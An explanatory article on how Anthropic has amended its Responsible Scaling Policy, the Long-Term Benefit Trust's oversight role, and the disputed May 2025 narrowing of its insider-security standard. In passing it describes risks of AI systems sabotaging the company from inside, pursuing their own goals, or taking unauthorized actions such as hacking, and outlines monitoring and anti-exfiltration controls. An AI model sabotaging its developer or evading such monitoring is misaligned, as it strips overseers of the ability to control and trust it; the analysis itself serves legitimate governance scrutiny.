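# How Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and defended changing it on its own authority

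## What is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and who may change it?

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a public document on how Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, will handle catastrophic risks from those models. It covers how the company tests models for dangerous abilities, what protections it puts around them, and who decides whether to go ahead. No law required Anthropic to write it. Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 in September 2023, drawing on a framework that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was developing with ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR. In that version, "catastrophic" meant harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic had published eight more versions by July 2026.

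Anthropic can change the policy without the consent of anyone outside the company. This power of unilateral revision is different from a unilateral commitment, which is a promise to act in a certain way whatever competitors do. In version 1.0, Anthropic made a strong unilateral commitment to stop scaling up its models, or hold back their release, whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. It added that catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own.

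By July 2026, Anthropic had given up a good part of its commitment while keeping its full power to revise the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the plans the company expects to carry out regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

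### The if-then design

The original policy borrowed its structure from biosafety levels, the US government's graded standards for handling dangerous biological materials. Just as a more dangerous pathogen calls for a stricter laboratory, a more dangerous model would call for a higher AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-1 was for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable to be of much practical use to an attacker. Anthropic put Claude 2 at this level. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed a low level of ability to act and copy itself autonomously. Each level required measures against theft or escape of the model and against misuse by its users.

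If a model reached a given level of ability, the policy required the matching protections to be in place before training or release continued. To detect this in time, Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. It aimed to design the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold safety margin, so that a model could keep training during testing without passing the level that was actually dangerous.

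If a model triggered a test before the protections were ready, training would pause while Anthropic examined whether the model was really dangerous or the test was too cautious. If the test was at fault, the company would write a better one, amend the RSP, and resume training. So from its first version, the RSP allowed Anthropic to end a pause by revising the policy. That is sensible when the test is bad, but it relies on Anthropic to judge the test on its merits when it has strong commercial reasons to end the pause.

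Revisions were also likely because the higher ASLs dealt with systems that nobody had built, whereas the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that exist. Anthropic compared the exercise to building an airplane while flying it. It defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3, and committed to defining ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) called the level of ability that triggers the rule a "capability threshold" and the measures that must follow "required safeguards". "ASL" now referred only to the safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with, say, no more than an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model with that ability needed the ASL-3 standards for both deployment and security. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well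 short of the threshold, it would treat the model as having passed it.

Version 2.2 also specified what Anthropic would do if ASL-3 safeguards were necessary but not ready. The chief executive could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those were not possible either, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one or, where the problem was security, delete the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It would also pause training of any model of comparable or greater ability until it met the security standard. The company thought it would rarely have to go that far. Version 3.4 drops most of these provisions. It keeps thresholds but no longer ties future ones to a fixed list of controls.

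### The amendment procedure

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose any change to it. The board of directors consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body with no financial stake in the company, and then votes. Anthropic publishes the new text and records the differences in a change log. The wording of this procedure has changed little in three years.

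| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Not specified | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive and RSO |
| Who approves | Board of directors | Board of directors | Board of directors |
| Who is consulted | LTBT, before the board approves | LTBT | LTBT |
| When the new text appears | Before the change takes effect | Before the change takes effect | On or before the day it takes effect |
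| Where the change is logged | In the policy document | In a change log | In a change log |

The one practical loosening is that Anthropic may now publish a change on the day it takes effect, whereas it used to promise to publish beforehand. The difference could be as little as a day, because the older versions set no minimum notice. None of the three clauses requires the company to seek public comment or give its reasons, although the change logs do give some.

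Much of the procedure rests with two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). They propose amendments, and the RSO also makes the judgment calls on what the existing text means. The chief executive sits on the board that votes on the amendments. An outside firm reviews compliance about once a year, but Anthropic limits that review to whether the company followed its procedures. The firm could therefore object to an amendment that skipped the board, but not to a bad amendment that went through the proper steps.

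In version 1.0, Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a new ASL or slightly changing the tests and security procedures, but this forecast didn't limit what the board could approve. The same clause described one situation that might lead to "a substantial loosening of these restrictions as an emergency response". A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, would have to be scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and AI would have to be useful in stopping it. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible.

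Version 2.2 has a different exception, in a footnote to the amendment clause, with conditions that are much easier to meet. It applies if another AI developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, in a way that poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total danger, so it might lower its required safeguards. If it did, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. It no longer had to consult governments first. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with version 1.0, in which Anthropic refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse.

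Version 3.4 contains neither exception, but it keeps the reasoning behind the footnote as a standing part of how Anthropic may justify going ahead with a model. The Trust now has a real say in that justification.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can and cannot do

Anthropic announced the LTBT in 2023 as an independent body of five trustees whose job is to keep the company balancing profit against its stated public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's board picked the first five, including Christiano. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. The trustees can ask the company for information, and the company can refuse on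 certain grounds, such as customer confidentiality.

Anthropic has since announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to the Trust. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October 2026, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. If he is right, that matters for the RSP because judging an amendment often means judging a technical claim about what a model can do.

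The board must consult the Trust before amending the policy, but it may approve a change that every trustee opposes. The Trust's leverage is indirect, because it elects and removes some of the directors who vote. According to loops (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the board had seven seats in October 2026, four of them for the Trust to fill. Directors elected by the Trust held three of those four seats (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan), and the fourth was vacant. This count excludes former directors, so the Trust may have elected more than three.

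The vacancy matters because, with six directors sitting, the Trust's three could all oppose an RSP change and still only force a tie. The chief executive breaks ties, and he is also one of the two people who propose the change. With the fourth seat filled, the Trust's directors could block an amendment if they all voted together. Nothing obliges them to vote as the trustees would like, but the trustees can replace them afterwards.

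Those figures predate Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, which Zinner describes in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that US companies make before selling shares to the public, confirms that directors chosen by the Trust are to hold a majority of the authorized seats. It also gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The cover does not mention the RSP or Anthropic's freedom to change it.

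From the start, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Morley and colleagues describe this as a failsafe for an experimental structure and say the required majority grows over time. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. As loops notes, the trust agreement is not public, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how secure the trustees are.

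The Trust's direct powers concern Risk Reports, the assessments of its models' dangers that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months. Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the trustees three things:

- They can require an external review of a Risk Report, or of parts of it, in public or in private.
- They approve the choice of reviewers, who may have no financial interest in Anthropic.
- They receive regular briefings, which had no formal basis in the policy before.

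The current text also requires an external review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information important for judging the risk. The Trust can determine on its own that the omissions are that serious.

Ordinarily the chief executive and the RSO approve a Risk Report, and the Trust sees it afterwards. But the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report when an argument from marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the risk Anthropic's models add given the risk that other companies' models already pose. This requirement gives the Trust a true veto where outside restraint seems most necessary. However, Anthropic does not define "major role", and the RSO is responsible for interpreting the policy. The veto also exists only in the RSP, so the board could remove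 it after consulting the Trust.

### What the law adds

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. That duty applies when directors vote on the RSP. The public cannot enforce it in court, however, because only stockholders can sue directors for breaching it, as Anthropic pointed out when it explained why it wanted a Trust.

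California has gone further with Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. No regulator has to approve the change. But a developer that fails to follow its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

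In the RSP's amendment clause, Anthropic promises to publish a change by the day it takes effect. The statute allows a month, but unlike the RSP, it requires a justification.

However, the statute probably does not govern changes to the RSP. In version 3.4, Anthropic says that the RSP may meet some regulatory requirements but is not meant to meet all of them, and that separate compliance frameworks deal with laws such as SB 53. The statute and the RSP also define "catastrophic" differently. Under the statute, an incident is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, while the RSP now uses the word for existential threats and the destabilization of global systems.

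If the law applies to a separate compliance framework rather than the RSP, Anthropic could rewrite the RSP without having to explain the change to California, as long as it left that framework unchanged. A large change in how the company tests and protects its models would probably have to appear in both documents, but a change to its promises about future conduct, which most of the dispute over the RSP has concerned, might only have to appear in the RSP.

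## What has each version changed?

Anthropic has amended the RSP eight times. The two large rewrites, versions 2.0 and 3.0, matter most. In each, the company dropped some firm rules and took on new duties to explain itself.

The table sorts the main changes by direction, based on Anthropic's change log at the back of the policy. The sorting is a judgment, and a few entries could go in another column. Version 3.4 was still the latest on Anthropic's updates page in mid-November 2026.

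| Version and effective date | Tightened | Loosened | Reorganized or clarified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 19, 2023) | First version | | |
| 2.0 (October 15, 2024) | New AI-research threshold; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Longer testing interval; no fixed tests or safety margin; autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint | "ASL" now means safeguards only |
| 2.1 (March 31, 2025) | New threshold for helping state weapons programs | No more promise to define the next ASL in advance | AI-research threshold split in two |
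| 2.2 (May 14, 2025) | | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 Security Standard | |
| 3.0 (February 24, 2026) | Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports, external review | Promise to delay depends on competitors | Whole policy rewritten |
| 3.1 (April 2, 2026) | | | AI-research threshold reworded; freedom to pause stated |
| 3.2 (April 29, 2026) | Trust gains powers over external review | | |
| 3.3 (May 26, 2026) | | | Threshold for novel weapons revised |
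| 3.4 (July 8, 2026) | Redactions must be disclosed | AI-research threshold narrowed; fewer staff see unredacted reports | Risk Reports have a coverage date |

### Version 2.0 and the rules Anthropic had missed

Under version 1.0, Anthropic specified its danger tests in advance and its board approved them. Version 2.0 instead required the company to make an affirmative case, using the best evidence available at the time, that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

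On paper this is the stricter rule, because it puts the burden of proof on the company. But an outsider can check a score on a named test much more easily than the quality of an argument. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, called version 2.0 a step backwards in October 2024, largely because it replaced measurable thresholds with qualitative descriptions.

Anthropic's later experience supports part of that criticism. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an AI-research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A fixed test would have let outsiders see where the threshold was,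 though it might not have been more accurate, since a model can pass or fail a test for reasons that have little to do with danger.

Version 2.0 also loosened the rule for models that can copy themselves and act autonomously. This ability no longer triggered ASL-3 protections. It became a checkpoint that led only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, was not dangerous enough to justify ASL-3.

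The company also began to define safeguards by the result they should achieve instead of listing specific measures. It moved many of the specifics to a web page, where it described its plans for ASL-3 as non-binding. These plans included filters that read a model's answers as it writes them, approval by several people for access to model weights, and fake weights to catch intruders. Technical measures go out of date, so there is a good case for keeping them out of a policy that needs a board vote to change. But this also means Anthropic could drop any of them without amending the policy.

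Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of version 1.0 during the first year.

| Subject of the rule | What Anthropic did | What changed in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every three months | Finished its latest tests three days late | Interval became six months |
| Autonomy tests named in the policy | Used different tests without amending the policy | Policy no longer prespecifies tests |
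| Drawing out a model's full ability | Left basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step | General duty to match the effort of a likely attacker |
| Sixfold safety margin | Did not design the tests in one area to establish it | Margin became an aspiration |

Anthropic relaxed three of the four rules and reworded the fourth in more general terms. It judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk at most. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better.

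Anthropic doubled the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter schedule had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The change was not a response to the three-day delay, which was trivial and could have been fixed with a week's grace period. A fourfold increase in effective compute still triggered a new round of tests, so a rapid scale-up could not go six months without one.

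The safety margin, which had justified training a model while it was being tested, was more important. Anthropic now said that the science of testing could not support confident predictions about the size of the margin, so version 1.0 had promised something the company did not know how to do. Dropping the number was honest, but it weakened the argument for training during testing. Anthropic acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions again if abilities stopped improving so smoothly.

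### The promise to pause

Version 2.0 kept the commitment to stop when safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and version 2.2 both open by describing the RSP as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing ..." without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what anyone else did, except in the footnote about reckless rivals.

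That changed in February 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". In its current form, the appendix commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
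- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all of the companies with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

If a single competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

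The appendix does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Commercial pressure to continue would be strongest in that case, and version 1.0 would have required Anthropic to stop. The appendix also uses "highly capable" only for models that cross the AI-research threshold. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would therefore not trigger either promise, although Anthropic separately says it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for such models. Anthropic also concedes that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether a situation applies.

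Some readers evidently wondered whether Anthropic would pause only in the circumstances listed in the appendix. Version 3.1 clarified that the company is free to pause whenever it thinks fit. As Anthropic said, this had always been true, and it does not oblige the company to pause.

Anthropic used that freedom in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to the release of its newest frontier model. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company also limited employees' use of the model, because without better safeguards it was more likely to help criminals or to take unauthorized actions such as hacking. Amodei said the delay could run past January and that Anthropic would try waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones.

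In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary moves toward rules he wants Congress to adopt. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing down. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will accept commercial costs when no rule requires it to. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if its leaders thought a delay was unnecessary and others disagreed, which is when a binding promise would matter.

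### What version 3.0 added

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of the old requirements. It lists dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments", but says it will grade itself on them in public and try not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it.

One of the substantial goals was to find ways around the company's filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it completed this in October 2026, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared against five months of bounties. Another goal was only to launch a set of ambitious security research projects. Anthropic met it by April and replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects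 themselves.

Risk Reports had no equivalent in the first two versions. Anthropic's earlier reports covered whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to assess the danger that remains with the safeguards in place and explain why the benefits justify it. If it thinks a model poses a significant risk, it must say so even when competitors' models are just as risky.

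METR (2026), the nonprofit whose early framework shaped the first RSP, reviewed what the February 2026 report said about automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a survey of model use was too small and too coarsely worded to show much about the risk.

The terms of review have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither. Anthropic promises more independence for the reviews that the RSP requires. Those reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

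However, the policy does not oblige Anthropic to act on a bad review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organization GovAI, welcomes the Roadmap and the Risk Reports as gains in transparency but notes that both still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic has adjusted the new system several times. In version 3.3, it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model now meets the threshold if it could substitute for one of a few hundred or so leading specialists, allowing a well-funded team to develop a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic says the revision better tracks the danger it is concerned about, but does not say whether the new threshold is easier or harder to reach.

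In version 3.4, Anthropic stopped promising to show the unredacted Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must now see it, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. A growing company has good reason to restrict its most sensitive information, but fewer employees can now compare the full report with the public one and catch misleading redactions.

### The AI-research threshold

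In version 2.0, Anthropic introduced a threshold for systems that can "significantly advance AI development", because such systems might improve AI faster than anyone could test it. In version 2.1, it split the threshold in two. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work", and the upper was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

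Version 3.0 described the acceleration as a doubling, in which AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. In the policy's current example, computing power and algorithms each normally contribute a threefold improvement a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold.

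A calculation by Cotra (2026) of METR, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows that the two readings are far apart. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding them takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally and computing power doesn't grow any faster, the researchers' contribution has to rise by the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra guesses that Anthropic today would need about ten times, because each discovery makes the next one harder. On the productivity reading, then, Anthropic would have met the threshold much earlier.

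The policy no longer includes the entry-level threshold. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that threshold. The corresponding test in version 3.4 is far harder to meet: whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. However, the main danger behind the old threshold was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, and Anthropic now has a separate threshold for that.

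The other way to meet the threshold under version 3.4 is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

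This version also ruled out a broader reading of the threshold. If AI does much of the research but progress from other sources slows, so that the overall pace stays the same, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It argues that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing rate, and that a steady pace may simply continue. This position is coherent, but it means the company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without meeting the threshold.

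### Meeting the threshold in November 2026

Even under the narrower definition, Anthropic may soon have crossed the threshold. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which saw the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that they had not.

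METR published a second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day, November 5. It estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a wide uncertainty range, from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Cotra, who did not work on the study or see the unredacted version, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the line.

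On November 10, Anthropic said in an amendment to its stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected acceleration.

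Acting on a forecast is the cautious choice, since Anthropic has acknowledged that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check the determination, because the company has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and it redacted its forecasts from METR's study.

The nearest threshold in version 2.2 was the upper one, dramatic acceleration. It called for safeguards stronger than ASL-3, meaning at least ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet written. Under that version, the company could not have trained or deployed a model past the threshold until adequate safeguards were in place. Even at the lower threshold, Anthropic had to identify in writing the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

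Version 3.4 instead sets out what the company plans to do:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats from both people and AI systems
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internal workings
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the participants in its bug bounty program
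- publish its findings in Risk Reports, with external review

These plans are demanding, especially the logging, which goes beyond what most companies would accept. However, the first item is a promise to research security, whereas the old threshold required the security itself. Anthropic now lists protection against theft by the most capable states only among its recommendations for the whole industry.

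It is also unclear which of the policy's firmer duties now apply. The compulsory external review and the promises to delay depend on Anthropic having a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic has said that it met this threshold but did not name a model that crossed it. The promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead also covers a model that it will "imminently develop", so that promise could already apply if the company had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic said only that it was still "evaluating the implications".

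## Did Anthropic lower the bar before activating ASL-3 in May 2025?

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, its safeguards against the theft of model weights. On May 22 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic promised less under the new standard than under the old one, so in that sense it did lower the bar. The dispute is over how much the standard was weakened and whether Anthropic changed it because it could not meet the old one.

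### Why Opus 4 came out under ASL-3

Anthropic chose the stronger protections before it knew whether Opus 4 needed them. It had judged an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, safe enough for ASL-2, but it expected later models to come close to the threshold for helping amateurs make weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted the new protections working before they were required and expected debugging them to take time.

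Opus 4 then did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests that stand in for the steps of making a weapon. Some outside testers told Anthropic the model was different in kind from any they had tried. None of this proved that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. On the day of release, Anthropic said it was still working out whether the model had done so, and that it might remove the protections if they turned out to be unnecessary.

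Anthropic described its decision as erring on the side of caution. That is fair, but the RSP required ASL-3 protections if Anthropic could not rule out the need for them, and Anthropic admitted that it could not. Its duty to have ASL-3 security in place may therefore have begun some time before the release.

The security work involved more than 100 new controls. Under one, an employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them, which would give Anthropic a better chance of noticing. Anthropic called these transfer limits preliminary and said it was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls.

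### What the footnote changed

The standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against attackers including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. A footnote limits the promise about employees. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable people working for a government. In version 2.2, it promised to mitigate only "basic" insider risk and excluded all "sophisticated insiders" and all state-compromised insiders, however capable.

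Anthropic's term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it refers to access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A basic insider is someone without such access. Taken literally, both definitions cover an employee who could request access but has not, though Anthropic presumably meant to count that person as sophisticated.

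Here is a hypothetical company with 1,000 staff. The numbers are invented, since Anthropic has not published the real ones.

| Hypothetical staff | Number | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to systems that process weights, and cannot request it | 699 | Covered | Covered |
| Can request temporary access | 250 | Covered | Excluded |
| Standing access | 49 | Covered | Excluded |
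| No access; works for a foreign government but is not highly sophisticated | 1 | Covered | Excluded |
| Highly sophisticated agent of a foreign government | 1 | Excluded | Excluded |

The standard covers 999 of these people before the change and 699 after it. If only 20 loyal employees could get access, instead of 299, the standard would still cover 978 after the change. The size of the change therefore depends heavily on how many loyal employees could get access, which only Anthropic knows. Even if that number is small, the people the standard no longer covers are the ones best placed to steal the weights.

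Under version 2.2, Anthropic no longer had to show that its safeguards were good enough to stop its most trusted staff, but it still supervised them. The two-person rule applies to them, and when Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it would keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders. In its non-binding plans of October 2024, it had also aimed to remove standing, high-privilege access to model weights.

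### Anthropic's reasons

On its updates page, Anthropic called version 2.2 a "minor revision". In the changelog, Anthropic argued that neither of the threats behind the standard called for protection against the excluded insiders:

- **Weapons made by amateurs.** The danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. This is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that reliably defeats its protections, than through theft. The "relatively small number" of employees who might be able to steal the weights does not change the risk much.
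- **Automated AI research.** The danger is mostly that AI systems will sabotage the company from inside, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

The first argument is reasonable. An employee who stole the weights would still have to run the model and get it to many people before it posed the danger Anthropic describes, whereas anyone can copy a jailbreak from a web page. A week later, however, Anthropic said in its report on the activation that stolen weights could give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" that its threat model was about. Both statements can be true if theft is dangerous but unlikely, but then the argument depends on very few employees being able to steal the weights, and Anthropic didn't say how many could.

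The second argument is weaker. Version 2.2 set two main requirements for any model that could automate entry-level AI research. One was the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to prevent theft, and that is a strange requirement if theft has little to do with the danger such models pose. The other, a written case that the company has dealt with the risks of misaligned models, fits the danger much better.

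### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticized the change the day after the release. He pointed out that Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes model weights. He guessed that it includes any way of working with the weights except through a tightly restricted interface, in which case the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff. He added that security-minded employees often judge their company's defenses by asking how easily they themselves could steal the weights, and that if the standard no longer covers them, they have less basis for complaining when they find the weights easy to steal.

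He also doubted that Anthropic could exclude insiders and still stop the outsiders on its list. Organized criminals often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. If a company cannot stop a dishonest employee, it may not be able to stop a criminal using an employee's account.

The two-person rule is a partial answer, because one stolen account should not be enough to get access. But the rule should also stop many employees who act alone, so the more Anthropic trusts it, the less reason it had to exclude them. The two cases still differ somewhat, because a real employee can invent a convincing reason for access and ask a friendly colleague to approve it.

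Greenblatt rejected both arguments in the changelog. He argued that models are becoming more valuable, so people will have reasons to steal them that have nothing to do with weapons, and a stolen model could then spread widely. He also argued that theft of a model that can do entry-level research is dangerous even if the thief has no interest in sabotage, because the model could help a less careful developer speed up its own work.

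His most important objection is that ASL-3 security had to be enough for every model until one reached the next thresholds, which Anthropic had set very high. To reach the weapons threshold, a model would have to help a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists come close to matching a world-class state bioweapons program. For the AI research threshold, the effective compute of the world's best model would have to grow about 1,000-fold in a year, compared with a historical average of about 35-fold.

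So the standard had to protect models much more powerful than Opus 4, which thieves would have much stronger reasons to steal. Greenblatt thought the lower AI-research threshold should already trigger ASL-4 security. Anthropic had not published an ASL-4 security standard when version 3.0 replaced the system of required levels in February 2026.

### Was Anthropic breaking its own rule?

Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had been out of compliance before May 14. He asked why the company would change the standard a week before the release if its security had already met the old one.

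The answer depends on when Anthropic decided it could not rule out ASL-3. If it decided before May 14, the old footnote applied for at least a few days. Anthropic would then have needed security that met the old standard, or interim measures that gave the same assurance. Greenblatt accepted that Anthropic might have met this requirement, for example by using measures that were too expensive to keep up for long, or by deleting any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the policy changed.

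If Anthropic decided after May 14, the old footnote never applied to Opus 4, and the company made its decision at most eight days before the release. Greenblatt thought such a late decision unlikely, and said it would be especially bad if Anthropic had delayed its evaluations until it had lowered the standard. A late decision would not by itself have violated the policy, which allowed about a month to test a notably more capable model and decide which safeguards it needed.

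The timing also has a less suspicious explanation. Before activating ASL-3, Anthropic had to write a report arguing that it met each part of the standard. Someone preparing that report might have noticed that the old footnote promised more than the company had ever thought necessary. This is speculation, and it does not fully clear Anthropic, because it suggests the company could not have shown it met the rule as written.

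The public documents do not settle whether Anthropic lowered the bar. They show that it narrowed its promise eight days before the release and published the change with its reasons. They do not show when it made its decision on Opus 4, how many staff were excluded, or how its security measured up to the old footnote. Anthropic had promised to publish information from time to time about potential noncompliance, and its updates page lists none for 2025. That is weak evidence in its favor, because Anthropic decides what to list.

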